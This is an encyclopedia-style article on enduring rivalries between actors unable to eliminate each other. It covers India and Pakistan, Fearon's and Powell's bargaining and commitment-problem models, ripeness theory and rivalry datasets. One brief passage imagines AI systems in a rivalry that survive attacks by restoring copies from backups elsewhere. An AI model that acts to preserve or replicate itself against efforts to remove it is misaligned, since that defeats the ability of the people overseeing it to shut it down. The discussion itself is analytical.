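# Enduring rivalries and protracted conflict between actors unable to eliminate each other

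## What it means for two rivals to be unable to eliminate each other

Some enemies threaten or fight each other for decades although neither can destroy the other. Political scientists call this an enduring rivalry or a protracted conflict, and India and Pakistan are a standard case. *India*, an entry in the Uppsala Conflict Data Program's record of armed conflicts, lists four wars between the two states since independence in 1947, three of them over Kashmir. The first ended with a ceasefire line that divided Kashmir. Wars followed in 1965, 1971 and 1999, and the line, slightly shifted, is still the de facto border.

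In April 2025 militants killed 26 tourists in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and in May the two states exchanged strikes for four days before agreeing to a ceasefire. The fighting and the ceasefire left the dispute over Kashmir no closer to being resolved, as the Toda Peace Institute's *Endless Strife in Kashmir* observes. The ceasefire was still holding in November 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Conflict Between India and Pakistan*, but the hostility continued. India had suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, an Indian destroyer and a Pakistani patrol vessel had collided in the Arabian Sea, and Indian border guards had shot dead two Pakistani civilians.

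A rivalry is a relationship in which the same two actors repeatedly threaten or fight each other and expect to do so again. Two states that fight one war and then stop preparing for another are therefore not rivals. Scholars call a rivalry enduring once it passes a minimum length and number of disputes, though the threshold varies by dataset. Diehl and Goertz's *War and Peace in International Rivalry* identified 1,166 rivalries since 1816 and labeled 63 of them enduring.

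Most such datasets count militarized disputes, episodes in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. The Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)* gives the official definition, which covers force short of war that a state explicitly directs at another state's government, forces, property or territory. India's air strikes of May 2025 would fit, but the killing of the tourists would fit only if the people coding the data attributed it to the Pakistani state.

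Rivals seldom do all the harm they can. Bounded conflict is hostility that the parties keep below what they could inflict, whether by agreement, out of habit or for fear of retaliation. India and Pakistan have agreed to some limits. In December 1988 their prime ministers promised not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and a 1991 accord requires their warships to stay at least three nautical miles apart in international waters. Such agreements can be incomplete. When their navy ships collided in September 2026, each government blamed the other's ship. A retired Pakistani vice admiral quoted in Hussain (2026), *India-Pakistan Navy Ship Collision Sparks Alarm over Unintended Escalation*, said they could do so because the accord sets a distance but no procedure for investigating an incident afterwards. Fear of retaliation is harder to document. Neither state used its nuclear weapons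 in 2025, which is consistent with such fear but also with aims too modest to need them.

A frozen conflict is one in which the war has stopped but the core issue is unresolved and there is no stable peace. The name is a little misleading, because frozen conflicts thaw from time to time, either toward negotiation or toward renewed fighting. The conflict in Kashmir has moved in both directions. Talks in 2004 and 2005 led to a bus service across the Line of Control. Fighting increased again from 2013, but after a new ceasefire in February 2021, UCDP recorded no further deaths that year. India and Pakistan fought again in 2025.

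### Out of reach, too costly, or able to regrow

Eliminating a rival means ending its existence as an organized actor able to resume the conflict. A rival can be defeated without being eliminated. In 1971 Pakistan lost a war with India, and with it East Pakistan, which became Bangladesh, but the rivalry continued.

An actor can be unable to eliminate its opponent in three ways. One is that it may lack any means of destroying the opponent. For example, the guerrilla bands of northeast India, where rebellion goes back to the 1950s, cannot destroy the Indian state however long they fight.

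An attacker may also have the means to eliminate its rival but be unwilling to accept the consequences. India and Pakistan could each devastate the other with nuclear weapons, but each would have to expect devastation in return. Much smaller losses can also deter an attacker that has little to gain. Fearon (2004), in *Why Do Some Civil Wars Last So Much Longer than Others?*, looked at 128 civil wars and found that some of the longest were between an ethnic minority at a country's edge and migrants supported by the state. He suggests that these rebellions are hard to eliminate entirely and so small that eliminating them isn't worth the effort.

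One rival can also defeat the other without preventing its recovery. American-led forces drove the Taliban from power in Afghanistan in 2001, but the movement rebuilt itself and retook Kabul in August 2021.

These cases differ in what would end the impasse. A new weapon or ally can bring an opponent within reach. If an actor is holding back because of the losses it would suffer, a greater willingness to accept them is enough, even with the same weapons. Against an opponent that can rebuild, the attacker has to destroy faster than the other side recovers, or cut off the recruits, money and sanctuary that it rebuilds from. The two sides of a conflict can also be stuck for different reasons. The guerrillas of northeast India cannot reach what they would need to destroy, while the government they fight may have better uses for its army.

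All of this rests on judgments that can be wrong or become outdated. Pakistan went to war in 1965 partly because it believed that India, beaten by China three years earlier, would be unable or unwilling to defend Kashmir, according to Atkinson, Jackson and Williford (2021), in *Rivalry, Uncertainty, and Militarized Compellent Threats*. India did defend it. In 2004, Fearon cited the war between Sri Lanka's government and the Tamil Tigers, a separatist army, as an example of a long military stalemate, but in 2009 the government's army destroyed the Tigers as a fighting force.

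Even in hindsight, it is hard to say whether Sri Lanka's government was unable to win before 2009 or had not yet tried in the right way. The same difficulty arises with other long wars, because observers may infer from a war's length that neither side could win, then use that inability to explain the length. Fearon concedes that this explanation is nearly a tautology, and that it is quite difficult to measure the balance between guerrillas and a state without relying on the outcome.

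### Why they do not settle

If both sides know that neither can win, a settlement should leave both better off. They could divide what they are fighting over roughly as the fighting divides it now, and avoid further losses. Yet rivals often keep fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, described this puzzle for wars in general, using a simple arithmetic example.

Two sides dispute a prize worth 100. If they fight, each has an even chance of taking all of it, and each loses 20 in the fighting, whoever wins. Fighting is therefore worth an average of 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 to each side. Neither should accept a settlement that gives it less than 30, and both should prefer any split between 30–70 and 70–30 to a war. These splits make up the bargaining range. An even split, for example, leaves each side 20 better off than fighting would.

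Let *p* be the chance that side A wins, and let *a* and *b* be the costs of war to A and B as fractions of the prize. A will accept any share above *p* − *a*, and B will accept any division that leaves A with less than *p* + *b*. The range of divisions acceptable to both has a width of *a* + *b*, which is more than zero whenever fighting costs anything. Unequal strength moves this range without closing it. If A's chance of winning is 80 percent and the costs stay at 20 percent of the prize for each side, A's share can lie anywhere between 60 and 100 percent. The range widens as the costs of war rise, so on this reasoning the most destructive wars should be the easiest to avoid.

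The result depends on three assumptions. There must be some true chance of victory, even if the sides estimate it differently. Neither side can prefer an all-or-nothing gamble to a guaranteed half of the prize. And the parties must be able to divide the prize, which looks doubtful for a place like Kashmir. Pakistan, founded as a state for Muslims, regards a mostly Muslim land as naturally its own, while India sees the same land as support for its claim to be a secular state.

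Fearon doubts that many disputes are indivisible by nature. Parties can pay each other, link one issue to another or take turns, and when they refuse, he thinks domestic politics is usually the obstacle. He grants that leaders since the rise of nationalism cannot trade land as easily as earlier princes did. Kashmir seems to support his view, since India and Pakistan have in practice lived with its division since 1949, though they have not agreed that the division is final.

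One side wins the war in the example, but neither wins when rivals cannot eliminate each other, so the case for settling looks even stronger. Suppose each side already holds half of the prize, worth 50, and loses 20 in a year of fighting that doesn't change the division. Each ends the year with 30, the same figure as in the example but without any chance of winning the other half, and each loses another 20 if they fight for a second year.

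When a conflict has lasted for years, ignorance of the enemy is a weak explanation for why it continues. Fearon argued in 2004 that after a few years of civil war, the fighters on both sides usually understand each other's capabilities, tactics and resolve, so they should be able to reach a deal based on the stalemate they both see. Atkinson and colleagues find India and Pakistan puzzling for similar reasons. Each country has had some seventy years to learn what the other can do and will endure, and further threats carry costs and risks but do little to resolve the dispute.

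Scholars have proposed several explanations, and more than one may hold for the same conflict:

- Private information: each side knows things about its own strength or resolve that it cannot credibly reveal, because it would gain by exaggerating them.
- Commitment problems: a settlement that both sides prefer fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it, and both know this.
- Income from fighting: war brings in money for some of those who wage it, for instance from opium, diamonds or coca.
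- Domestic politics and beliefs: years of hostility create groups at home that want the rivalry to continue, and leaders answer to them.
- Patrons: an outside power supplies a party with money, weapons or protection, and so carries part of the cost.

The arithmetic helps distinguish these explanations. If war costs each side 20 and both are certain of victory, each values war at 80, and no division of 100 can give both that much. At the same costs, the range of settlements both would accept disappears once each side puts its own chance of winning above 70 percent. Two old enemies are unlikely to stay that optimistic, which is why private information looks weakest as an explanation for the later years of a conflict. Atkinson and colleagues reply that uncertainty returns, particularly about resolve, when a new leader takes office, the balance of power shifts, or one of the rivals acquires another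 enemy.

Income and patrons offset the cost of fighting. If outside money covered the full cost of 20 for both sides, each would value fighting at 50, and the range of divisions both would accept would shrink to a single point, the even split. A commitment problem can prevent a settlement without narrowing that range, because neither side trusts a division to hold even when it would suit them both.

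The example treats each side as a single person who both decides on war and suffers its losses, so its arithmetic fits domestic politics less well. Fearon set aside cases in which leaders enjoy the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. He did this to keep the theoretical question clean, but said he thought such cases were very important in practice.

### What the evidence can settle

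A formal model can prove that certain assumptions are enough to keep two sides fighting indefinitely, but it cannot show whether any actual rivals meet those assumptions.

Statistics on many rivalries help there because they show what tends to accompany long ones. But rivalries aren't assigned at random, so a pattern in the data may have an unmeasured cause. The counts also depend on many small decisions by their compilers. The Correlates of War Project reviewed queries about nearly 150 disputes for a 2007 update and changed its entries for 74. Its current data stop in 2014. In civil wars, even the end date can be a matter of opinion. Fearon counted a truce as an ending only if at least two years of peace followed, and he admits that the end dates of some wars, where the killing fades and returns without a treaty, will remain contestable.

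Surveys and experiments can measure what people in a society at long conflict believe and how much a message or an event shifts those beliefs, but not whether leaders act on them. A historian of a single rivalry can trace who decided what and in which order, which no dataset records, but cannot test how the rivalry would have gone without nuclear weapons or a patron.

Researchers can easily have language models play the same conflict game hundreds of times, changing one condition at a time, but they are observing behavior in a game, where the players have no real territory or population to lose. Real cyber operations have real stakes, but the public record includes only those that somebody detected and disclosed.

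People ask this question about AI systems because software is easy to copy and restore, so a system might survive any single attack. If an attacker wiped one running copy of a rival system, the same system might be running again within hours from a backup elsewhere. Nobody has yet studied a rivalry between AI systems that cannot eliminate each other, so any conclusions about one drawn from human cases are inferences.

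## Formal models of fighting that neither side can win

A formal model of war is a game whose rules specify who can act and when, what each side knows, and how much each side values every outcome. The modeler looks for an equilibrium, a pair of plans in which neither side could do better by changing only its own plan. Such a model can explain a war without winners if both sides keep fighting in equilibrium even though some settlement would leave both better off.

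In 1995 Fearon reduced the possible reasons why rational leaders start wars to private information and commitment problems, plus a third that he found less convincing, stakes that the parties cannot divide. Explaining why some wars last for decades requires further argument.

### Bluffing and attrition

Ignorance can explain a war only if the two sides also have a reason to lie, because otherwise they could tell each other what they know. Suppose the prize is again worth 100 and war costs each side 20. A's army is either average, with a 50 percent chance of winning, or strong, with an 80 percent chance. A knows which, but B doesn't. War is worth 30 to an average A and 60 to a strong one.

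B now makes a single offer. If it offers 60, A accepts whether it is average or strong, and B keeps 40. If it offers 30, an average A accepts and B keeps 70, but a strong A goes to war. That war is worth nothing to B, because its one-in-five chance of winning 100 only just covers its costs. If B thinks there is a 75 percent chance that A is average, the low offer is worth 0.75 × 70 = 52.5 to it, more than the certain 40 from the high offer. So B makes the low offer and accepts a 25 percent risk of war. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, calls this a risk-return trade-off.

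B would offer 60 if it knew that A was strong. But an average A would also claim to be strong to get 60 instead of 30, so B can't rely on the claim. Fearon noted that two sides may still be able to build reputations if they deal with each other often enough in similar enough situations. Old rivals are more likely than most to meet these conditions.

Fighting can convey resolve in a way that talk cannot. In the war of attrition model, each side suffers losses for every period it holds out, and whichever quits first gives up the prize. Each side knows its own endurance but not the other's. Because those with little endurance quit early, holding out is evidence of resolve, and the war should end once the fighting has revealed which side would outlast the other. In December 2001, Hamas, the Palestinian armed movement, described its suicide attacks as part of a war of attrition that would force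 Israel to recognize Palestinian rights.

Fearon accepted in 2004 that this explanation is plausible for the early phases of an insurgency, but objected that in later years the enemies know each other too well for it to apply. Suppose a government initially thinks the rebels could hold out for anything from one to ten years, all equally likely. Once they have lasted eight years, the government has very little left to learn about how long they can hold out.

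The objection is about plausibility, not logic. If one in ten of the rebel movements still fighting gave up each year, however long they had already fought, a government would learn nothing from eight years of fighting about how much longer its own rebels would last. A war of attrition could then continue for decades without anybody learning when it would end. But it seems unlikely that an army would learn so little about its opponent from twenty years of ambushes and interrogations.

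Powell instead objects that the usual information models don't fit Britain's path to war in 1939. In these models, two sides that know everything about each other always settle, so learning about an opponent should make peace more likely. Britain spent the 1930s uncertain about Hitler's aims and made concessions that might have satisfied a less ambitious opponent. It went to war because it had become fairly sure what kind of opponent he was. A few days before the war, Foreign Secretary Lord Halifax wrote that he saw no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east.

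### Stakes that cannot be divided

Fearon's doubts about indivisible stakes were mainly practical, but Powell's argument is more general. Suppose two states cannot divide a valley, and a war would give each an even chance of getting all of it. They could draw lots instead. In the example with a prize of 100, the draw is worth 50 to each side and the war only 30. A lottery works at any odds, since the states can set it to match their chances in the war. Fearon mentions that Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts and so avoided wars among themselves.

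If two sides draw lots for a valley they cannot divide, the loser still has its army and no reason to hand the valley over. Powell compares this to non-binding arbitration, where the losing party can go to court anyway. On his account, an indivisible stake is a kind of commitment problem, which leaves two explanations for war rather than three: private information and commitment problems. If private information fades with time, commitment problems must be the main explanation for long wars.

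### Fearon's game between a government and rebels

In Fearon's 2004 model, a government and a rebel group care about the same region. Control of the whole region is worth 1 per period. Neither side has private information, so any fighting must have another cause.

Each peace period begins with a random draw that makes the government either strong or weak. Weakness might follow a sharp economic downturn, the loss of foreign aid or the death of a dictator. The government then chooses how to divide control of the region between itself and local leaders, who are also the potential rebels. If the government is strong, another peace period follows. If it is weak, the rebels can start a war.

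A war period can end in three ways. If the rebels win, they run the region from then on and the game ends. If the government wins, a peace period follows. If neither wins, first the government and then the rebels decide whether to keep fighting. The government loses the region for good if it stops. If the rebels stop, the game returns to a peace period, in which the government will probably be strong again. If neither stops, there is another war period.

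The behavior of the two sides depends on a few quantities:

- ε, the chance that the government is weak in a peace period
- α and β, the chances per war period that the rebels win and that the government wins
- *g* and *r*, the wartime payoffs of the government and the rebels, meaning what each gains per period while fighting, minus the costs of fighting
- δ, the discount factor, which is how much a benefit in the next period is worth compared with the same benefit now

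Wartime payoffs can be positive, since rebels may tax villages or sell drugs and government forces may plunder. Fearon assumes only that the two sides' payoffs, *g* + *r*, sum to less than 1. War therefore always wastes something, so there is always some division of the region that both sides would prefer to fighting on.

In what Fearon calls the Fight Equilibrium, the government keeps the whole region whenever there is peace, the rebels attack whenever the government is weak, and neither side ever stops once a war has begun. Each plan justifies the other. Rebels who expect to be shut out have nothing to lose by attacking, and a government that expects an attack at the first opportunity has no reason to share. The equilibrium exists when both of these conditions hold:

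*g* ≥ −βδ / (1 − (1 − ε)δ)

*r* ≥ −αδ / (1 − δ)

Each side prefers fighting to giving up only if its losses per period stay within a limit. Suppose that each side has a 5 percent chance of winning in any war period, that the discount factor is 0.9 and that the government is weak in one peace period out of ten. The rebels will then fight on as long as they lose no more than 0.45 per period, nearly half the value of the region. The government's limit is lower, about 0.24, because its victory lasts only until the next rebellion, whereas the rebels' victory is permanent.

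Once a war starts, its expected length is 1/(α + β) periods. That is ten periods if α and β are both 5 percent, and fifty if both are 1 percent.

If neither side can ever win, α and β are both zero and the war has no expected end. The right-hand sides of both conditions also become zero, so the equilibrium requires only that neither side's wartime payoff is negative. If these payoffs are positive, each side does better by fighting an unwinnable war than by giving up, because a side that gives up gets nothing. Both would go on fighting even if they knew that they would never win and that some division would suit them better.

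The model also covers conflicts in which fighting never starts. A government that would lose heavily by fighting keeps a region until the government becomes weak, then gives the region up without a war. Fearon interprets most decolonization this way. Britain and France gave up the large majority of their colonies without a fight, although Britain showed in Kenya that it could crush a rebellion within a few years. Wars occurred where the colonial power had strong economic or domestic reasons to stay, as in French Algeria and Portuguese Angola. If the rebels would lose too heavily by fighting, they submit even when the government is weak.

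### Why a better deal can be out of reach

The government could offer the rebels a share of the region to end the fighting, but the rebels would have to judge whether it would honor the offer once it was strong again.

With a discount factor of 0.9, the whole region, worth 1 per period forever, is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 today. Neither side can win a war, and during one the government receives 0.2 per period and the rebels receive 0.3. An endless war is therefore worth 2 to the government and 3 to the rebels, so half the region's value is lost. Both sides would be better off with any permanent division that leaves the government between 20 and 70 percent of the region.

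Now consider a government that has promised to share, but is strong and thinks about breaking its word. It can take the whole region now and keep it until it is next weak, when the rebels will start a war that never ends. The payoffs in the appendix to Fearon's model give the value of this course. Let *P* be what it is worth to the government to enter a peace period in which it keeps everything. If the government is weak in one period out of ten,

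*P* = 1 + 0.9 × (0.9*P* + 0.1 × 2), so *P* is about 6.2.

If it is weak in only one period out of fifty,

*P* = 1 + 0.9 × (0.98*P* + 0.02 × 2), so *P* is about 8.8.

If the government breaks the promise, it gets 1 immediately and 0.9 × *P* from the next period on, for a total of 6.6 if weakness is common and 8.9 if it is rare. The government will accept a fixed share of the region only if it is worth at least as much, which means at least 66 percent of the region if weakness is common and 89 percent if it is rare. The rebels can get 3 by fighting, so they will not leave the government more than 70 percent. A fixed division that gives the government between 66 and 70 percent therefore works if the government is often weak, but no fixed division works if it is seldom weak.

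The parties could try something more flexible, such as giving the rebels more whenever the government is weak. The most accommodating deal would let the government keep the whole region in the current period if it is strong and hand over all of it if it is weak. A strong government would then have nothing to seize today, and only the later gains from breaking its promise would count. Even then, those gains plus the value of war to the rebels cannot exceed the 10 that the region is worth. Fearon's general condition has the same form. No peaceful equilibrium exists if

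δ × (the government's value of entering peace under the Fight Equilibrium) + (the rebels' value of war) > 1/(1 − δ).

| | Weak in 1 period out of 10 | Weak in 1 period out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Government's gains from the next period on, after breaking a deal | 5.6 | 7.9 |
| Rebels' value of fighting | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Sum of the two claims | 8.6 | 10.9 |
| Available | 10 | 10 |
| Can peace be sustained? | Yes | No |

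In this example, a peace deal can hold only if the government is weak more often than about one period in 23. A more stable government therefore makes peace harder to reach. The government keeps its word because it could face another rebellion when it is next weak, much as the threat of retaliation can sustain cooperation in other repeated games, but this threat has little effect if the next period of weakness is far off.

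The conditions for the Fight Equilibrium hold in both columns, but peace is possible only in the left-hand one. There, the same two parties with the same payoffs could share the region in peace or fight over it forever, depending on what each expects the other to do.

More income from fighting can also rule out peace. Suppose that the government is weak in one period out of ten, but smuggling or a foreign patron raises the rebels' wartime payoff from 0.3 to 0.45. The two claims now sum to about 10.1, so there is no peaceful equilibrium. The rebels would still do better with a well-chosen share of the region than by fighting, but they now need a larger share to stop, and the more the government concedes, the more it gains by taking everything back. Fearon uses this to explain why the civil wars in his data tended to be longer when rebels funded themselves with contraband.

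He explains the long wars between ethnic minorities and state-supported migrants in a similar way. If the majority group includes many farmers with little land, both sides know that the government will come under pressure to let those farmers settle in the minority's region, whatever it has promised. This pressure gives the government more reason to break a deal.

Fearon suggests that policy analysts look at international monitoring, and the example gives an idea of how strong it would need to be. In the right-hand column, the claims exceed the available value by 0.9. Peace would be possible if an outside power could reliably impose a penalty slightly larger than that, a little less than one period's income from the region, on the government for breaking its promise. The endless war costs the two sides 5 between them, so a fairly modest penalty could be enough if the government were sure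 of facing it.

Barbara Walter, a political scientist, argued in 1997 that disarmament is the central obstacle to ending civil wars, because neither side can risk being the only one to disarm. Fearon replies that the rebels could keep their guns and agree not to use them. His own model doesn't require them to disarm. Its commitment problem arises because a truce gives the government time to recover, and the model assumes that a strong government is safe from rebellion. Where well-armed rebels could attack even a strong government, promises would be easier to enforce than the model implies.

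### Large and rapid shifts in power

Powell showed that the same mechanism underlies several kinds of war that scholars had treated separately. In his model, two sides are dividing something that yields benefits over time. Either can use force to secure a share, but force destroys part of the total, and the share each could secure changes over time. The side growing stronger cannot credibly promise to accept less tomorrow than it could then take by force. If its strength will grow enough, its rival does better to fight today.

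Suppose war destroys a fifth of the prize and gives the winner the rest. A declining state has a 60 percent chance of winning now but only a 30 percent chance from the next period on. Fighting now is worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 48 percent of the prize to it. If it waits, its rising rival will demand the 0.7 × 0.8 = 56 percent it could then expect from war, leaving the declining state 44 percent. The rising state could concede the whole prize for one period, but that would add little for a state that cares about the long run. So the declining state attacks. If its chance of winning were to fall only to 40 percent, waiting would leave it 52 percent, and it would keep the peace.

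For patient states, war follows when the shift is larger than *d*/(1 − *d*), where *d* is the fraction of the prize that fighting destroys. Here the threshold is 25 percentage points. Powell's more general condition is that the increase in what the rising side could secure by force exceeds everything the two sides would save by not fighting.

A first-strike advantage has the same effect, because a state that holds back for one period hands the advantage to its opponent. A concession that makes the next one harder to refuse, such as giving up the Golan Heights, from which an army can dominate the land below, can also have this effect. But in an earlier model of Fearon's that Powell analyzes, if power changes smoothly with territory, one side concedes territory gradually without a fight. Fighting requires an abrupt change in power, as when control of a single mountain pass changes the odds.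 The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both of Fearon's mechanisms to states racing to develop superintelligence.

Powell counts Fearon's civil war game as one of these cases. In that game, power shifts when the government recovers from a moment of weakness, and this could happen again after every truce, which helps to explain why such a conflict lasts. A single shift in power can explain why a war breaks out, but not why it continues thirty years later. The size and speed of the shift also matter. If one rival's economy slowly outgrows the other's, the two can adjust their settlement as they go, so this growth alone should not keep them fighting.

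These models do not fully fit rivals that cannot eliminate each other. In the example above, war settles the matter because one side loses everything. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) criticized existing models of commitment problems for explaining why fighting starts but not how it could solve the problem without destroying one of the parties. If neither side can destroy the other, the fighting has to change something else to solve the problem, and in Fearon's unwinnable war it never stops because nothing changes.

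Powell also describes a commitment problem that arises from the cost of preparing for war. A state that deters its rival has to pay for an army every year, so it may prefer to fight once to try to eliminate the threat. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship. He wrote that the country might have to consider starting a war at the most favorable moment.

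Whether a state does better by attacking or deterring depends on the attack's chance of success. Suppose deterrence takes a fifth of the state's income every year, while an attack would permanently cost it a tenth of its income if it succeeded and all of it if it failed. With a 90 percent chance of success, attacking leaves the state with 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of its income on average, more than the 80 percent it keeps by deterring. With an 85 percent chance, the average falls to 76.5 percent, so the state does better to keep deterring. Rivals with little chance of eliminating each other therefore have good reason to stay armed and wait, as long as neither expects a weapon that would change the odds.

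### Keeping the army too weak to win

Fearon's game takes the chances of victory as given, but in *Persistence of Civil Wars* (2010), Acemoglu, Vindigni and Ticchi let the government set them by choosing among three army sizes. The government worries about what the army will do after the rebels have lost.

A small army cannot threaten the government, but in each period it has only a limited chance of ending the rebellion. A medium-sized army defeats the rebels at once, but its soldiers know that the government will want to cut their numbers after the war and cannot credibly promise not to. If the government fails to downsize the army quickly enough, the soldiers seize power. An oversized army also wins at once and is too strong for anyone to downsize. It has no need to seize power, because the government has to pay it well forever.

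An example with invented numbers illustrates the ruling elite's choice. The elite gets 100 per period in peace with a small army, 80 with an oversized one and 40 under military rule. A small army has a 5 percent chance per period of ending the rebellion. After a medium-sized army wins, the elite has a 70 percent chance of downsizing it before it can attempt a coup. The discount factor is again 0.9, and the example ignores the extra wages of a larger army during the war. The table gives each choice's total value to the elite, first for a remote rebellion that reduces the elite's income to 90 and then for one that reduces it to 50.

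| Army | Remote rebellion | Damaging rebellion |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 931 | 655 |
| Medium-sized | 828 | 788 |
| Oversized | 810 | 770 |

When a rebellion is remote, the elite keeps its army small and accepts a war that will last twenty periods on average, even though it could win in one. It builds an army that can beat the rebels only if they threaten its income. Acemoglu and colleagues find that a government is more likely to tolerate a rebellion when it keeps receiving income during the war, for example from natural resources, and when military rule would be costly. A state that is good at raising taxes may also be more reluctant to build a strong army, because there is more for the soldiers to take.

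Their example of a government that left its army weak is Mobutu's Zaire, and they think he most likely did so because he feared the military. In the Philippines, Ferdinand Marcos built a strong army to fight communist rebels and then faced a coup. From the 1960s, Egypt, Iraq and Syria had oversized armies that received large concessions, and the Egyptian military attempted a coup when President Sadat tried to reduce it. These cases appear in a footnote as illustrations and do not test the model.

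In this model, a government's inability to eliminate its opponent is its own choice. An observer who saw only the fighting would miss this and conclude that the government couldn't win. The model explains why a government doesn't win, but the rebels in it make no decisions and nobody can offer them a settlement. Explaining a long war may also require Fearon's model, which shows why a government doesn't make peace.

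### When a stalemate hurts

Many diplomats think of stalemate as an opportunity. Henry Kissinger wrote in 1974, while U.S. secretary of state, that "stalemate is the most propitious condition for settlement" (quoted in National Research Council, *International Conflict Resolution After the Cold War*, 2000). I. William Zartman, a scholar of negotiation, turned this idea into a theory. His *The Timing of Peace Initiatives* (2001) argues that parties resolve a conflict only when they are ready, which happens when they can no longer get a satisfactory result by acting alone. He calls the situation that makes them ready a mutually hurting stalemate, in which neither side can escalate to victory and both find the deadlock painful.

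Whether the parties negotiate depends on their own view of their situation, not an outsider's. According to Zartman (2007), in *Ripeness revisited*, a painful stalemate pushes them into negotiations, but they also need to see a way out that pulls them toward an agreement. The pressure has to continue while they negotiate, or they may lose interest.

Zartman's claim and Fearon's model of unwinnable war mostly apply to different wars, although they seem to conflict because both sides in Fearon's model know they are stuck and still fight on. Zartman's parties suffer from the deadlock. In Fearon's unwinnable war, both wartime payoffs are positive, so each side misses out on a better deal but still does better by fighting than by giving up. If the payoffs turn negative while victory remains impossible, the conditions for the Fight Equilibrium fail, and at least one side would rather stop. Zartman's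 claim holds most clearly in this case.

Some wars fall in between, hurting both sides while leaving either a chance to win. Suppose both wartime payoffs are −0.2, the government is weak in one period out of fifty, and the discount factor is 0.9. If each side has a 10 percent chance of victory per period, the two claims in Fearon's condition sum to about 10.5 against the 10 available. Peace is then impossible because, although both sides are suffering, their hopes of victory are too high. If each side's chance of victory falls to 3 percent, the claims sum to about 8.1 and peace becomes possible. So when fighting hurts both sides, a firmer stalemate does help make peace possible, as Kissinger thought. It also makes any war that still occurs last longer, nearly 17 periods on average instead of five.

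When fighting is profitable, a firmer stalemate can have the opposite effect. Fearon finds that it may improve the rebels' position compared with being shut out, so the government has to offer them more and has more reason to break its promise later. This is also why he distrusts explanations based on the balance of power. A coup and a guerrilla war might have the same odds of eventual success, but a coup is over in days and a guerrilla war can last decades. The length of a war depends more directly on how often the fighting is decisive than on whom it favors.

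Fearon's model also has a counterpart to Zartman's way out, which is a deal that the government would still honor once it was strong. Without such a deal, more pain doesn't help end the war until it becomes bad enough to make one side give up. A mediator who waits for the two sides to tire of fighting may therefore wait in vain if they lack a guarantor.

The payoffs in these models are those of the leaders who decide whether to fight. A war can ruin a region while its commanders, in Fearon's phrase, "make out like bandits," and a stalemate that hurts only the population gives neither leadership a reason to stop.

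### What the models cannot show

Nobody has measured the payoffs these results depend on. An observer might estimate what rebels earn from coca, but not how much they value the hope of victory or how often they expect the government to be weak. Inferring these things from the war's continuation would be circular.

Fearon presents the commitment problem only as a conjecture whose implications fit the record. The fit is weaker evidence than it might seem, because he sorted his civil wars by length, looked for patterns, and then built a model to account for them. He writes that he should have set aside a third or half of the cases at random to test the patterns. He suggests that future research might examine whether the mechanism operated in particular wars, which would mean finding out what rebels said to each other about the government's promises.

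The models also leave out things that their authors consider important. In Fearon's game only the government can break a deal, although he notes that governments also worry that autonomy may strengthen regional radicals who will then demand more. Most of the models treat each side as one person. Powell sketches a version with two factions inside a state, where the faction in power may choose war because victory would help it stay in power. That motive weakens as victory becomes less likely, so this version explains little about leaders who benefit from a war they don't expect to win.

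None of these games has anything between war and peace, which is a more serious omission for rivals who hold back. Fearon's two sides either fight or don't, and a period of war does the same harm however long the war has lasted. They cannot shell a border for a day and stop, send a warning before a strike, or agree to spare each other's cities. The models can explain why India and Pakistan might remain enemies, but not why they stopped fighting after four days in May 2025.

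## Statistics on rivalries between states

A pattern in the history of India and Pakistan might be peculiar to them. To find out what long rivalries have in common, political scientists have compiled lists of pairs of rival states, usually starting in 1816, and looked for what accompanies long rivalries or precedes their end. Their results depend heavily on which pairs they count as rivals.

### Who counts as a rival

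Most lists of rivalries start from militarized disputes. Diehl and Goertz call a rivalry enduring if it includes at least six disputes over at least 20 years. In their data for 1816 to 1992, 63 of the 1,166 rivalries meet this standard.

Klein, Goertz and Diehl (2006), in *The New Rivalry Dataset*, extended the data to 2001 and checked more explicitly whether the disputes between two states were connected. For example, two neighbors that clash over fishing in one decade and over a border in the next may have two separate quarrels rather than one long one. The new list has 290 rivalries.

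According to Cox (2010), in *Why Enduring Rivalries Do—or Don't—End*, the political scientist D. Scott Bennett counted two states as rivals if they had five disputes over 25 years with a clear issue connecting them. In later work, Bennett dated a rivalry from when the states reached the required number of disputes, rather than from their first dispute. This changes the measured length of a rivalry.

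William Thompson identified rivalries by whom leaders saw as enemies, rather than by the number of disputes. According to *Strategic Rivalries* (Echevarria, 2026), he defines strategic rivals as states that see their relationship as more adversarial than cooperative, belong to the same competitive league, and have recurring disputes or threats that could become military. They need not have fought each other. Thompson's list had 173 strategic rivalries when he and two colleagues analyzed it in 2007. *Perceptions of Rivalry* (Dreyer, 2014) reports that 85.5 percent of these had at least one militarized dispute and 45.7 percent had a war, which means about 25 had no militarized dispute.

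A later version by Thompson and Dreyer lists 197 rivalries going back to 1494. The longest, between Austria and France, lasted from 1494 to 1918. Territory was the main issue in 45 percent of the rivalries, and influence or rank in another third.

These rules produce very different lists of rivalries. Cox reports that Michael Colaresi, Karen Rasler and Thompson compared six lists and found only 23 rivalries on all of them, though some of the others partly overlap. Klein and colleagues, for example, count the United States and Haiti as rivals because American troops repeatedly intervened in Haiti, while Thompson leaves them out because Washington never regarded Haiti as a threat. A finding about rivalries may therefore hold for one list but not another.

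Lists built from disputes can also lead to circular reasoning. If researchers select the pairs of states with the most disputes, their finding that rivals often have disputes follows partly from how they chose the pairs. Thompson's approach avoids this problem, but it requires researchers to judge from diplomatic records whom leaders feared. They usually know which pairs later went to war, which could bias their judgments.

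### How much of the fighting involves rivals

Rivals account for about two-thirds of all disputes between states, according to figures Dreyer takes from Diehl and Goertz. He gives the same share for wars, citing the 2007 book by Colaresi, Rasler and Thompson, which uses strategic rivalries. Echevarria cites the same book for higher shares of wars: 77.3 percent from 1816 to 1999, 87.2 percent from 1900 to 1999, and 91.3 percent since 1945.

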